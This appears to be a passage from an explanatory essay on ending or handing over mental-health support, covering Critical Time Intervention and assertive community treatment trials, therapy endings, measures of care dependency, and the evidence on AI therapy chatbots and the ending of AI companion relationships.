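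The worker also has to test the supporter, because a client may ask for help competently and still get nowhere if the clinic doesn't return his calls. CTI workers interviewed for a study in *Interventions to improve discharge from acute adult mental health inpatient care* said that success depended on their own relationships with the client and with his main supporter, and on the relationship between client and supporter. Only that last relationship has to continue after the worker leaves. The worker's final tasks, as listed by CEBC, a Californian register of programmes, include stepping back to make sure that the supporters can function independently.

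Silence is harder to interpret, because a client who has stopped ringing the worker may be taking his problems to the psychiatrist or to no one. To find out, the worker has to ask the psychiatrist as well as the client.

### Trials of Critical Time Intervention

Susser, Valencia and colleagues (1997), in *Preventing recurrent homelessness among mentally ill men*, tested CTI with 96 men who were moving from a shelter into housing. They randomly assigned the men to nine months of CTI plus the usual services, or to the usual services alone. Over eighteen months, the men with CTI spent an average of 30 nights homeless, compared with 91 for the others. The difference did not shrink after CTI ended, which is encouraging because the gains from some other programmes have faded once staff withdrew.

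Daniel Herman and colleagues published a second trial in 2011, with 150 formerly homeless men and women who were leaving psychiatric hospital care in New York. Nine months of CTI were added to the usual services for 77 of them. The main outcome was homelessness during the last 18 weeks of an 18-month follow-up, months after CTI ended. Among participants followed to the end, 3 of 58 in the CTI group had spent at least one night homeless in those weeks, compared with 11 of 59 in the group that received only the usual services.

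The prevalence of homelessness fell from 19% to 5%, a little less than fourfold. *Supporting Vulnerable People During Challenging Transitions* (Manuel, Nizza and colleagues, 2022) calls this a fivefold reduction in prevalence, but it was the odds that fell about fivefold (odds ratio 0.22, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.88). The numbers are also so small that the difference would probably not have been statistically significant if two more people in the CTI group had been homeless. A separate review, *The effectiveness of case management interventions for the homeless*, notes that the effect was not significant over the full eighteen months.

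Manuel and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of CTI. Five of the six that measured housing found a benefit, and all five were American. Susser, Herman and Conover co-authored the review, so they were partly judging their own method. But the separate review also found promising effects on housing in three of four trials. A 2025 meta-analysis of eight controlled studies also found less homelessness with CTI, though the average effect was small.

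Trials outside the United States have been less encouraging:

| Where the people came from | Number | Length of CTI | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch shelters | 183 | 9 months | 9 months | No difference in housing; better family support |
| A psychiatric hospital in Rio de Janeiro | 71 | 9 months | 9 months | No effect on mental health or social support |
| An emergency department in Toronto | 166 | 4–6 months | 12 months | No significant fall in emergency visits |
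| British prisons | 150 | 6 weeks | 12 months | Better continuity of mental health care |

In the Netherlands, few people in either group became homeless again, and the usual care was already intensive, so CTI had little room to improve outcomes. The Dutch and Brazilian researchers stopped measuring at nine months, when CTI ended. Their results count against CTI as a form of help, but they can't show whether support lasts after the worker leaves.

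Even the successful trials leave it unclear why CTI works. Other people may have taken over the worker's role, clients may have learned to handle landlords and money themselves, or the worker may simply have got them through the most dangerous months. Further analyses of the 2011 trial fit the first explanation. People in the CTI group reported better access to care and fewer changes of case manager, and they spent fewer days in psychiatric hospital in the nine months after CTI ended. Manuel and colleagues still consider the mechanism unclear. Researchers could settle the question by recording whom clients turn to in a crisis after the worker has gone, and whether that person helps.

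### Workers who think they are following the method

CTI workers can be poor judges of whether they are following the method. Cummings, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing fidelity to Critical Time Intervention (CTI) for homeless-experienced persons*, asked 17 case managers at 15 American agencies for homeless veterans to rate their own CTI work. All of them thought they were delivering it well or ideally. Experts then reviewed case records with them and found that each fell short on at least one core part of the method. Four agencies did not deliver it adequately overall. Staff turnover and lack of skill explained some of the shortfall, and some agencies' rules about how often to visit conflicted with CTI.

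In the same programme, Clair, Cordasco and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impacts of critical time intervention implementation on health service utilization*, compared 3,005 veterans at agencies that introduced CTI with 6,046 others. They expected CTI to increase primary care visits, because CTI workers are supposed to connect clients with regular doctors. But veterans at the CTI agencies made about 2% fewer of these visits and used less of every other service. These veterans were healthier at the start, which may explain some of the difference despite statistical adjustment.

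Among the agencies that used CTI, those that followed it adequately had 4% more primary care visits and 16% fewer emergency visits than those that didn't. Clients may have been seeing a regular doctor before their problems became emergencies. But nobody randomly assigned agencies to follow the method well, and a well-run agency might get better results with any method.

### When one therapist replaces another

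Therapists who leave a job also have to hand over their clients. Rabinowitz and colleagues say there is little research on endings in general, so therapists have to borrow much of their guidance on transfers from related work such as CTI.

Suppose the nurse whose depression score fell from 22 to 13 has made no progress since, and her therapist takes a job in another city. If he sends a referral letter and she joins a waiting list, she may go two months without help and then have to tell a painful story again to a stranger. She may well decide not to bother, and the clinic's records would still show a completed referral.

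A joint meeting before he leaves would make this less likely. The nurse would hear how he describes her and could correct him, and the new therapist could ask both of them what they have tried. If he held the meeting a month or two before his last day, as CTI workers do, he and the nurse would still have time to deal with a bad match.

The 2011 CTI trial offers some indirect evidence for introducing clients to their worker early. Herman and colleagues estimated that CTI cut the odds of homelessness tenfold when clients had met their worker at least three times before leaving the institution. The estimate assumes that only these 42 clients benefited and that the other 35 gained nothing from nine months of CTI. The true reduction is probably smaller, but an early start may still have helped.

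Good records save the new therapist from repeating what has already failed, and they can prevent misunderstandings. Herman and Conover describe Roderigo, who avoided group activities at his new residence, which made the staff unhappy. His CTI worker knew from the shelter that he was shy and would join in if staff let him take his time. The worker explained this to them, and Roderigo stayed. Without that history, staff might easily have judged him uncooperative. Records can also mislead. A new therapist who reads that a client is "resistant" may look for signs of it, so it helps if the client knows what the notes say.

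The client also needs time to talk about losing the old therapist. Travis, a 22-year-old who had survived a suicide attempt, began missing meetings in his last month of CTI. He said he was busy with his music, and the staff at his residence thought he was thriving. His worker insisted on seeing him and suggested it might be hard to lose her even if he could manage without her. He admitted he was afraid he might "slide back down that hill". She told him his sadness was a sign of health, because earlier losses had left him only angry and confused.

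Herman and Conover chose these cases to teach the method. The cases show how a transfer should go, but we can't use them to estimate how often the same conversation makes no difference, or how often clients who skip their last meetings are simply busy.

### What a successful handover needs

The worker has to know who actually helps the client, and official records may not show this. Hal, another of Herman and Conover's clients, insisted on moving in with his mother. His money kept disappearing, apparently on alcohol for her, and she eventually threw him out. After he also left a supported residence, an aunt took him in and helped persuade him to return to it. A worker who had never met the family would probably have listed the mother as a source of support and overlooked the aunt.

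The client also has to agree to the worker's contacts with other people. If she asks a shopkeeper to open an account for a client of a mental health programme, the shopkeeper learns something about him that he may want to keep private. They should settle in advance whom she may approach and how much she may tell them, much as the newly promoted manager and her coach agreed on what her boss would hear. (A chatbot normally has no contact with such people at all.)

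Finally, a particular person has to accept responsibility. Before Frank's worker stepped in, his psychiatrist hadn't asked about side effects and the residence staff saw only an angry man who smelled. Each was doing part of the job, but nobody was coordinating their work. Herman and Conover want the worker to find someone at an agency who will coordinate the client's psychiatric care, including his medication. That person has to agree to the role, know the early signs of trouble and have time to act on them.

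Time may be the hardest of these to find. *Critical Time Intervention* (2017), an American evidence summary, puts a typical CTI caseload at 10 to 15 clients and the cost at $6,633 per client. A case manager at a busy clinic may have far more clients and a much smaller budget for each. CTI normally ends on its planned date even if no one suitable can take over, so a carefully run ending may still leave the client without anyone to call.

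## When ending is the wrong goal

Some practitioners would say that a client with nobody to call should have kept his worker. They don't think independence is the right aim for everyone. People with severe and lasting illnesses may lose their gains once support stops, and many people live well while depending on help. Disabled activists in the independent living movement, which took shape in California around 1970, define independence as control over the help one gets. By that definition, a man who needs a carer to get dressed is independent if he chooses the carer and what time he gets dressed.

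### What happened when intensive support stopped

The best-known evidence of harm from withdrawing support comes from an experiment that Leonard Stein, a psychiatrist, and Mary Ann Test, a social work researcher, began in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1972. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Community treatment of the mentally ill* describes how they randomly divided 130 people seeking admission to a psychiatric hospital into two groups. The participants had been hospitalized five times on average, and about half had schizophrenia. Half received hospital treatment, usually for less than a month, and then ordinary aftercare. The other half stayed out of hospital, with rare exceptions, and got fourteen months of intensive help where they lived.

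Staff were on call day and night. They taught patients to cook, budget and take the bus, and if a patient didn't turn up for work, they went straight to his home to find out why. They also let patients face the consequences of their behaviour. If a patient disturbed his neighbours, staff encouraged the landlord to tell him directly that he would be evicted if he carried on.

The programme worked well while it lasted. During the first year, 6% of the community group had to go into hospital. In the comparison group, 34 of the 58 people who had gone into hospital at the start had to go back. The community patients worked an average of 225 days, compared with 89 for the comparison group, though some of them worked in sheltered workshops. They also had fewer symptoms and were more satisfied with their lives.

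In the final months, staff gradually withdrew and introduced the patients to existing local services, then ended all contact. This was a fairly careful ending, with both tapering and a transfer, but the patients' symptoms returned very quickly. They began to do worse at work, they lost their gains in satisfaction, and their use of hospitals slowly rose.

In an earlier paper, *Alternative to the hospital*, Stein and Test assumed that patients kept returning to hospital mainly because they lacked coping skills and were too dependent, and that they could best learn skills and autonomy in the community. If a lack of skills had been the main problem, fourteen months of teaching should have had a more lasting benefit.

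When the programme ended, the patients fell back towards the level of the comparison group, but there is no sign that they ended up worse off than people who had never had it. Stein and Test stopped the programme for everyone, so they could not compare these patients with others who continued. The Institute for Research on Poverty considers the local services inadequate for such patients, and a handover to better ones might have preserved more of the gains. Even so, the speed of the decline suggests that the support itself had been keeping many of these people well.

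### Moving stable clients to lighter care

Stein and Test's programme became the model for assertive community treatment (ACT), in which a team of mental health workers looks after about ten clients per staff member, mostly in the clients' own surroundings. *Clinicians' Perceptions of Challenges and Strategies of Transition from Assertive Community Treatment* (Finnerty, Manuel and colleagues, 2014) traces ACT's lack of a time limit to the decline after the Wisconsin programme stopped. Evaluators treated a "no discharge policy" as a sign that an ACT team was following the method, whereas the same policy would violate the CTI method.

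Many people took "no time limit" to mean "for life". But long-term studies suggest more than half of people with severe mental illness recover over time, so some clients were probably getting intensive care they no longer needed while others waited for a place.

Teams that moved selected clients to lighter care have mostly had good results. Hackman and Stowell, in *Transitioning clients from assertive community treatment to traditional mental health services* (2009), followed 67 people who had left ACT in Maryland. After 40 months on average, 48 were still in lighter care. The other 19 had gone back to ACT or dropped out of the lighter care. The two groups did not differ significantly in demographics, diagnosis or treatment. The study was small and could have missed real differences, but a team can't assume it will know in advance who will cope.

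In a study that Finnerty and colleagues summarise, Rosenheck and colleagues found that clients who moved to lighter care improved more than those who stayed, and that only about 6% returned to more intensive services. The clients who moved on were probably doing well already, which may be why their teams chose them, so the finding doesn't mean that leaving made them better.

*Clinical Factors Associated with Successful Discharge from Assertive Community Treatment* reports less encouraging results. Of the 240 American veterans it covers, 21 left ACT during the study, and 11 of those agreed to a follow-up. Six of the 11 had a poor outcome within nine months, such as going to prison. Veterans did worse if their clinician had given "disengagement" as the reason for discharge. Eleven people are far too few to give a reliable rate, but the link with disengagement makes sense, since patients who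 disengage have not completed treatment.

New York State tried to make moving on a routine part of ACT. It introduced a scale for judging readiness, meetings where teams could learn from one another, and reports twice a year on how long clients stayed. According to Psychiatric News' *NY State Initiative Helps Patients Move Toward Recovery With Less Intensive Services* (2017), the median stay fell from 44.4 months in 2008 to 32.4 months in 2014. The records of people who left changed as follows:

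| Among people who left ACT | 2008 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had substantially met the programme's goals | 13% | 25% |
| Had outpatient care within 90 days | 50% | 61% |
| Went into psychiatric hospital within 90 days | 14% | 13% |

(The last two rows cover only people eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes.)

The steady hospital rate suggests that teams did not shorten stays by pushing out people who were about to relapse. But even in 2014, three-quarters of those who left had not substantially met their goals, and nearly four in ten had no outpatient care in the next 90 days. Hospital use in Wisconsin rose only slowly after support stopped, so a 90-day follow-up could have been too short to show a similar rise in New York.

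Finnerty and colleagues asked 49 New York team leaders what kept clients in ACT. The leaders expected clients to fear losing the stability they had achieved, and some clients had been told that ACT was for life. In one county, every clinic that might take over had a waiting list of four to six months. Some obstacles came from the teams. Staff would miss the clients, and leaders wanted each worker to have some clients who were doing well, because a caseload of only people in crisis is demoralising. Staff need support with that strain, but it is a poor reason to keep a client in ACT.

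One leader had been told from the start that "we are not keeping them forever", so the team began teaching clients to do things themselves as soon as they arrived. Others thought some clients with jobs and pleasant lives would never show up at an ordinary clinic. New York also borrowed from CTI for its ACT Transitions Model, which spreads the move over nine months and treats it as a vulnerable period when clients need extra support (*CTI informs pilot ACT transition model in New York State*, 2009).

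### How clients feel when an ending is forced

An ending can hurt clients even when it does not cause a relapse. In the studies that Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed, people whose therapy ended early or because of outside circumstances typically felt regret and believed they needed more treatment. They were more likely to be hurt and angry if the therapist had decided to end it. Sorrow and self-doubt were common regardless of who had decided.

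The worst version may be the therapist who simply disappears. Clients whose therapists had stopped replying without notice felt frustrated, anxious and resentful. They often put the silence down to something in the therapist's personal life or to their own behaviour, though they still held the therapist responsible. These feelings faded with time. (People who suddenly lose a chatbot they have confided in may well react in a similar way.)

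A client who feels she needs more treatment may be right, particularly if the work was only half done when the clinic lost its funding. But the feeling alone does not show that she will do badly without more treatment. The studies recorded emotions around the ending and mostly did not test how clients coped a year later. They give therapists good reason to avoid sudden endings and to warn clients early, but much less reason to avoid endings altogether.

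### Intermittent therapy and the open door

Nicholas Cummings, an American psychologist who worked for many years at the Kaiser Permanente health plan in California, thought that therapists worried too much about endings. He proposed that they work more like family doctors. A doctor treats a patient's pneumonia and then stops, though everyone knows the patient may get ill again. Cummings saw therapy as something people interrupt and resume throughout their lives. He promised patients that he would not abandon them while they needed him, and in return asked them to help make him obsolete as soon as possible.

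Suppose a woman has six therapy sessions at 24 because she panics on buses. She returns at 31 for four sessions after a difficult birth, and at 52 for ten sessions after her husband dies. Each course is a treatment episode with its own goal, and she graduates from the first when she can take the bus to work. Her return at 31 doesn't mean the first course failed, because she comes back with a different problem.

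Cummings's approach removes much of the pressure to settle everything before the last session, but it depends on the client coming back in time. Many of the people Stein and Test treated tended to drop out when their symptoms became acute, which is when they most needed help. An ACT team would go and look for them, whereas a therapist who waits for clients to return might not know that anything was wrong. Researchers seem never to have properly tested planned pauses against continuous therapy, so the case for intermittent therapy rests mainly on clinical experience.

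Many therapists remain available to clients after therapy ends, and a quarter of the therapists in one study had contacted former clients themselves. In a study by Hartlaub and colleagues, two-thirds of patients contacted their therapist again within three years, by visiting, telephoning or writing.

That figure comes from psychoanalysis, where patients have often seen the same person several times a week for years, so it is probably too high for a twelve-session course of CBT. The patients mainly wanted to deal with issues about the ending itself. This could mean that the endings had been incomplete, or that a short visit was enough to complete them. Either way, a therapist who counts every former client's call as a relapse will misjudge many of them. Telling clients they can return also helps little if they then have to wait six months to be seen.

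### Maintenance and adjustable support

For people who relapse often, therapists can continue treatment at a low intensity after recovery. Frank, Kupfer and colleagues (1990), in *Three-Year Outcomes for Maintenance Therapies in Recurrent Depression*, studied 128 people who had recovered from at least their third episode of depression. Those who then had monthly sessions of interpersonal therapy, which deals with relationships and losses, stayed well for about a year and a half on average. Those who had only check-ups and a placebo stayed well for less than a year. People who continued medication stayed well longer than those who had monthly therapy.

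Monthly sessions for three years are far more than a few booster sessions, and few of these patients would count as having graduated. But an extra half-year without depression is valuable to someone who has had it three times or more. Whether she would fall ill again without the monthly sessions matters more than whether she "depends" on them.

A team can also keep a client permanently and vary how much it does. In flexible ACT, staff visit often during a crisis and less often when the client is stable, so nobody has to decide on a final ending. *Flexible ACT Generally Comparable to Standard ACT or Intensive Case Management* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports on a Toronto study that compared 237 patients in flexible ACT with similar patients in standard ACT or intensive case management. The two groups had the same rate of hospital admissions, but the flexible ACT patients made 65% more emergency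 department visits in the six months after the new model was fully in place.

The researchers suspected that changes in case managers' workloads were the cause. The Toronto teams also offered no crisis help outside office hours, so a patient in crisis at night had little choice but to go to hospital. The admission figures suggest that varying the intensity is reasonably safe, at least over ten months, but stable clients still need someone to contact if their condition worsens.

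### Measuring dependence on a helper

Those who want a clear ending worry that permanent support makes clients dependent. Testing this requires a way to measure dependence on a therapist. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, knew of no questionnaire that measured it directly, so they wrote one. They tested it on 742 Dutch outpatients, half of whom had already had more than 50 sessions.

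The Care Dependency Questionnaire has 18 statements, which patients rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (fully agree). They fall into three subscales:

| Subscale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Submissive dependency | 5 | "I present all my decisions to my therapist" |
| Need for contact | 4 | "I have a need for contact with my therapist" |
| Lack of perceived alternatives | 9 | "Only my therapist can help me with my problems" |

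Geurtzen and colleagues also wrote statements about feeling close to the therapist, such as feeling understood, but removed them because they seemed to describe a healthy relationship. They also removed statements about passivity, such as a dislike of taking the initiative in sessions, because these had more to do with a patient's general personality than with the treatment.

The questionnaire gives fairly consistent results. When 25 patients filled it in twice within two weeks, their two total scores correlated at 0.80. Scores were only weakly related to having a dependent personality, which suggests that people can come to depend on a therapist without depending on others in general.

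But the questionnaire measures what patients believe, and their beliefs may be correct. A man with schizophrenia who agrees that his problems would continue without treatment is probably right, and his answer raises his score. The questionnaire therefore can't distinguish dependence from justified reliance. That would require finding out how the patient copes without the therapist. The questionnaire also has no cut-off for "too dependent", so Geurtzen and colleagues could not say how many of their patients were.

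A few other studies do give rates. Geurtzen and colleagues cite research by Leitner and colleagues on the risks of psychotherapy, in which 18% of current and former patients reported feeling highly dependent on their therapist. The figure is self-reported and may include people whose dependence lasted only a few weeks. In another study, summarised by Rabinowitz and colleagues, 14.3% of patients gave a need for independence as a reason for leaving therapy, though some of them may have been ready to leave rather than too dependent.

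In coaching, the figures come mostly from the coaches. In 2014, Carsten Schermuly and colleagues asked 123 coaches in Germany about unwanted effects on their most recent client, including dependence on the coach, and more than half reported at least one effect. Coaches may not notice that a client has become dependent, or may see it as loyalty, so they could easily underreport it.

### Is dependence a stage of treatment or a side effect?

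People in distress often need to depend on someone, and attachment theory (which concerns the bonds that make people feel safe) treats this as normal. A patient who trusts the therapist may also be more willing to try something frightening, such as getting on a bus. If so, dependence helps treatment work and should fade as the patient recovers.

The opposing view is that dependence crowds out other sources of help. Geurtzen and colleagues compare it to romantic relationships, in which people tend to find other possible partners less attractive. A patient with a good therapist may similarly start to undervalue her friends' advice and her own judgement, and so stay in treatment longer than she needs to.

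Their results fit parts of both accounts. Patients with higher dependency scores had somewhat more severe symptoms (a correlation of 0.21) and lower morale. They also had better working relationships with their therapists (correlations of around 0.3), which the researchers had not expected. They reported very slightly less support from friends and family (−0.08), which is weak evidence that dependence on a therapist crowds out other support. Because patients answered the questions only once, the study can't show whether dependence made them worse or whether the sickest patients relied most on their therapists.

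Passivity was more strongly associated with trouble. Patients who waited for the therapist to take the lead had much lower morale (−0.45) and a worse relationship with the therapist. So a client who will miss her therapist but arrives with her own plan for the session is probably better off than one who would leave without regret but never decides anything for himself.

*Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, a later study of people in intensive day treatment for depression, supports the more worried view, suggesting that dependence "might negatively affect outcome". Levels of dependence changed over time and did not seem to be related to the type of treatment. But patients were not randomly assigned, so this too could reflect how ill they were.

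Berk and Parker, whom Geurtzen and colleagues quote, think both sides are partly right. They argue that therapy needs some dependence to work, but that dependence can undermine a patient's sense of mastery, can begin early and may grow as therapy goes on. If this is correct, the direction in which dependence is changing matters more than its level. The postman could reasonably have relied heavily on his therapist when his depression score was 17. If he still brought her every decision once it had fallen to 8, she should be concerned, because his dependence would have outlasted the illness that justified it.

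### Who should end, pause or continue

The evidence is too thin for firm rules, but it suggests different arrangements for different needs:

| Need | Example | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A problem the person can learn to handle | Panic on buses | End, and explain how to come back |
| A problem that returns after long good spells | A second episode of depression | Pause, with agreed signs for returning |
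| Frequent or dangerous relapses | A fifth episode of depression | Continue at low intensity |
| A lasting illness or disability that requires practical help | Schizophrenia with repeated loss of housing | Continue, and regularly review how much help is needed |
| A treatment that has stopped helping | A depression score stuck at 13 | End this treatment and arrange another |

A person can need several of these at once. The man with schizophrenia may always need someone to watch over his medication, but he can still learn to shop for himself and graduate from help with shopping. His team would be wrong to assume that he needs every kind of help because he needs one.

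Teams will sometimes misjudge whether a client is ready to leave. If a team keeps a client who could manage alone, it uses a place that someone else needs and may teach her to doubt herself. If it discharges a client who can't manage, she may lose her job or home before anyone notices, then wait months to get back in. When a team is unsure, it should therefore reduce its visits before it closes the case, and keep the client's place open long enough to catch a slow relapse. The Wisconsin experiment suggests that a relapse could take considerably longer than 90 days to appear.

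## What a chatbot lacks without a treatment episode

A team can hold a place open for a former client only if it has a record of who they are, what help they received and when it ended. The company behind a general chatbot rarely has such a record for a user who once asked about panic attacks. The user never formally began a course of help, so there is no end date to record.

### What an episode supplies

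Suppose an accountant starts writing to a general AI assistant in March about her anxiety before presentations. She already uses it every day for spreadsheets and letters.

A therapist would begin by measuring how bad her anxiety was. The assistant's log contains only her messages, and she probably writes about anxiety mostly on bad days. Unlike a questionnaire, a message such as "dreading Thursday" doesn't produce a score that can be compared with a later one, so there is no way to calculate whether she has reliably changed.

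The therapist would also help her name the problem. Her messages may be about presentations one week, her sleep the next and a row with her sister the week after. An assistant that answers whatever comes up could be useful every time without bringing her any closer to a goal. Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, distinguish the feeling of being heard from lasting change in how people experience themselves and others. They include growing reliance without better functioning among the signs that a chatbot isn't enough. To notice this, someone has to find out how she functions at work, which she may never mention in her chats.

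In therapy, she would agree to a plan that allowed the therapist to ask about her symptoms and set uncomfortable homework, but she has only accepted the assistant's terms of service. If the assistant asked her about panic attacks while she was fixing a spreadsheet, she might well object that she had never agreed to let anyone monitor her health.

An expected end would give her a reason to try a presentation without help. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in psychotherapy*, Jesudason, Bacchi and Bastiampillai (2025) worry that constant access could instead feed anxious people's wish for reassurance and make them less able to live with uncertainty. They present this as a risk and have no data on how often it happens. Constant access also has a benefit, because she can get help at two in the morning before a presentation, which therapists rarely offer.

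A therapist who is unsure about a client can consult a supervisor, and a licensing board can discipline a therapist who does harm. Kabrel (2025) argues in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* that a chatbot trained on therapy manuals and overseen by clinicians or engineers still doesn't have equivalent preparation or responsibility. For the accountant, this means that nobody is responsible for noticing that she has asked for the same reassurance forty times since March, or for checking on her in the autumn.

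Plenty of human therapy lacks something on this list, since many clients never set a goal and many clinics never contact people after the last session. But a clinic that wants to add a follow-up call already has a client, a problem and a closing date, all of which a developer would have to create before adding one for the accountant.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

In May the accountant stops mentioning her anxiety, though she still uses the assistant every day for work. Several things could have happened:

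- She has recovered. She gave three presentations in a month and slept well before each.
- She has given up. The breathing exercises didn't help, so she now calls in sick on presentation days.
- She has changed apps. She writes to a therapy chatbot every night, more than she ever wrote to the assistant.
- She has lost access. Her employer moved everyone to company accounts, and she doesn't want her boss to read about her panic attacks.

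In every case, the log shows spreadsheets and letters and nothing about anxiety. The company can't tell from this whether she is well or hiding at home, so it will sometimes be wrong whether it counts her silence as recovery or as failure. With an app that only treats anxiety, the company could at least tell when she left, but it can't tell that here because she still uses the chatbot for spreadsheets every day.

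A developer might look for clues in the user's work messages. A request for help with slides could mean she is presenting again, but she may be making them for a colleague who has agreed to stand in for her. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, doubts that anyone can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, since people in very different states can write similar things. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people directly after a conversation, for example, how certain they feel of a belief or how strongly they want to continue, and to find out how they slept and what they did next.

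A therapist can at least call to ask about a missed appointment, but the accountant has no appointment to miss, so nobody has a reason to ask.

### AI products that do have episodes

Some chatbots do offer help with a beginning and a planned end, often because researchers needed one for a trial. The best-known example is Dartmouth College's Therabot, which is generative, meaning that it composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the Therabot trial as the first of a generative therapy chatbot.

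*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. (Dartmouth's announcement gives the size of the trial as 106, which is only the Therabot group.) Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks. The prompts then stopped, but users could keep chatting for another four weeks.

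National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives these results:

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Average fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Advantage of Therabot for anxiety | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Advantage of Therabot for weight concerns | 0.82 | 0.63 |

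(The last two rows are in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally a large effect.)

The depression scores come from the PHQ-9. England's talking therapy service counts a change of 6 points on it as reliable. If the changes followed a bell curve, about half of the Therabot users improved by at least that much in the first four weeks, compared with about three in ten people on the waiting list. That is a substantial difference for software people used for about six hours in total.

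The gap in depression between the groups was 3.5 points at week four and 3.7 at week eight. Almost all of Therabot's advantage therefore appeared while the app was prompting people, and it lasted for at least a month after the prompts stopped. But users still had access during that month, so the trial can't show how they would have coped without Therabot.

Therabot also had something close to clinical supervision. Trained staff checked its replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. A company that removed the staff to save money therefore couldn't assume the same results or safety.

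Part of the benefit may come from expectation, because participants knew whether they had been assigned to a chatbot or a waiting list. Around 27% were also receiving other treatment. Kabrel would prefer a control group that talks to a chatbot with no therapeutic content, and follow-up of at least six to twelve months. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* also calls for larger trials with an active comparison.

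Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to assessment alone. This design is more demanding than a waiting-list comparison because it can test whether a purpose-built treatment offers anything beyond a general assistant. With about 60 people in each group, though, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

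An episode can also be a single session. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested a scripted chatbot that gives one session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. The chatbot doesn't need to judge whether they can cope alone, because a human service is due to take over.

Commercial products can collect starting measurements too. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a mental health chatbot between May and September 2025 and had agreed to answer questions about their symptoms, social connections and treatment goals. The study had no control group, and two of its four authors worked at Slingshot AI, an AI company. Still, it suggests that some users will provide a baseline and a goal if asked.

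### Do the gains from AI therapy and coaching last?

An older and longer comparison comes from coaching. In 2022, Nicky Terblanche and colleagues published two ten-month randomised trials, one with human coaches and one with a scripted AI coach. In both, people who were coached made more progress towards their goals than the control group, and by the end the AI coach had done about as well as the human coaches.

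The trials did not randomly assign clients between human and AI coaches, so differences between the two groups of clients could have hidden a difference between the coaches. The AI coach also stuck to goals and action plans, which are much easier to script than the manager's talk with her coach about why she can't let go of her team's reports. Ten months is long for this research, but the coaching continued throughout, so the trials measured progress only while a coach was available, as the Therabot trial did with its chatbot.

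*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials of therapy chatbots that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety, but no substantial effect at the three-month follow-up.

Users may have lost their gains, or the control groups may have caught up, since many people recover without treatment. If the gains fade, the accountant needs booster sessions or a longer course. If the control groups catch up, the chatbot still helped by sparing her some months of anxiety, but it made no difference after that.

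The finding may also be out of date. Brenner and colleagues cite a separate review of 75 studies of clinical efficacy, only 16% of which tested chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind today's assistants. Most of the others tested older kinds of chatbot. Newer models may not produce more lasting gains, however, because better conversation during treatment doesn't guarantee better coping afterwards. AI therapy needs studies that follow people for a year or more after treatment, as the relapse studies of human CBT did.

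### How relationships with AI end now

Outside trials, a relationship with a chatbot tends to end because the company changes something or the user leaves. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), an MIT Media Lab study, examines such endings. It draws on 307,717 posts, excluding deleted and empty ones, from five Reddit communities about AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

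The researchers read a random sample of 500 posts and found that 50 discussed an ending. They counted new content restrictions and changes of model as endings, as well as shutdowns and users deleting the app. They then searched the whole collection with a language model, which flagged 86,551 posts. They read about 800 of these in several rounds, until they stopped finding new patterns.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues refer to more than 80,000 posts that discuss endings, which is probably a large overestimate. If 10% of all the posts were about endings, as in their sample, the total would be about 31,000. When they tested the language model on that sample, 27 of the 68 posts it flagged were not about endings. The conclusions are based on the 800 posts that human readers reviewed, which are enough to describe how endings feel but not to count them.

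Users who blamed the company often believed that their companion was still intact behind the new restrictions. They tried to rescue it by copying old conversations into other services or looking for ways around the safeguards. Some got stuck in these attempts, and one described being "addicted" to a cycle of rebuilding the companion and losing it again. People who treated the chatbot as a tool were more likely to be annoyed about the quality of the service.

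Users who ended the relationship themselves generally showed greater closure. They made fewer attempts to get the companion back and were more likely to move on. One made it a rule not to return to the chat, send a last message or replace the character. Another had realised through talking to a companion that they were transgender, had come out in real life, and wanted to stop "hiding in a digital space". This was something like a graduation, though it was unplanned. But a married man who had uninstalled his app because it was taking over his life wrote that he felt empty and broken.

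Choosing to leave may not have caused the closure, because people may do so only once they are ready, as in therapy. Endings chosen by users were also less common in the posts, and someone who deletes an app and feels fine has little reason to write about it on Reddit. The study may therefore make endings look more painful than they usually are.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major companion platform with a deliberate ending, so they designed a companion that has one. They made it a cloud because people expect clouds to disperse. When a shy user has contacted a friend, the app invites them to consider finishing and later reviews what they have learned. The designs are prototypes, and it is unknown whether they would bring closure.

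### Changes that nobody warned users about

Kelly and colleagues, who have written about people suddenly losing a mental health chatbot, sort these events by whether the company planned the change and whether it warned users:

| | Users are warned | Users are not warned |
|---|---|---|
| **The company planned it** | A scheduled end with gradually less contact | A model update or new paywall that changes the service overnight |
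| **The company did not plan it** | A security problem that closes the service at short notice | A server failure, or a grant that runs out |

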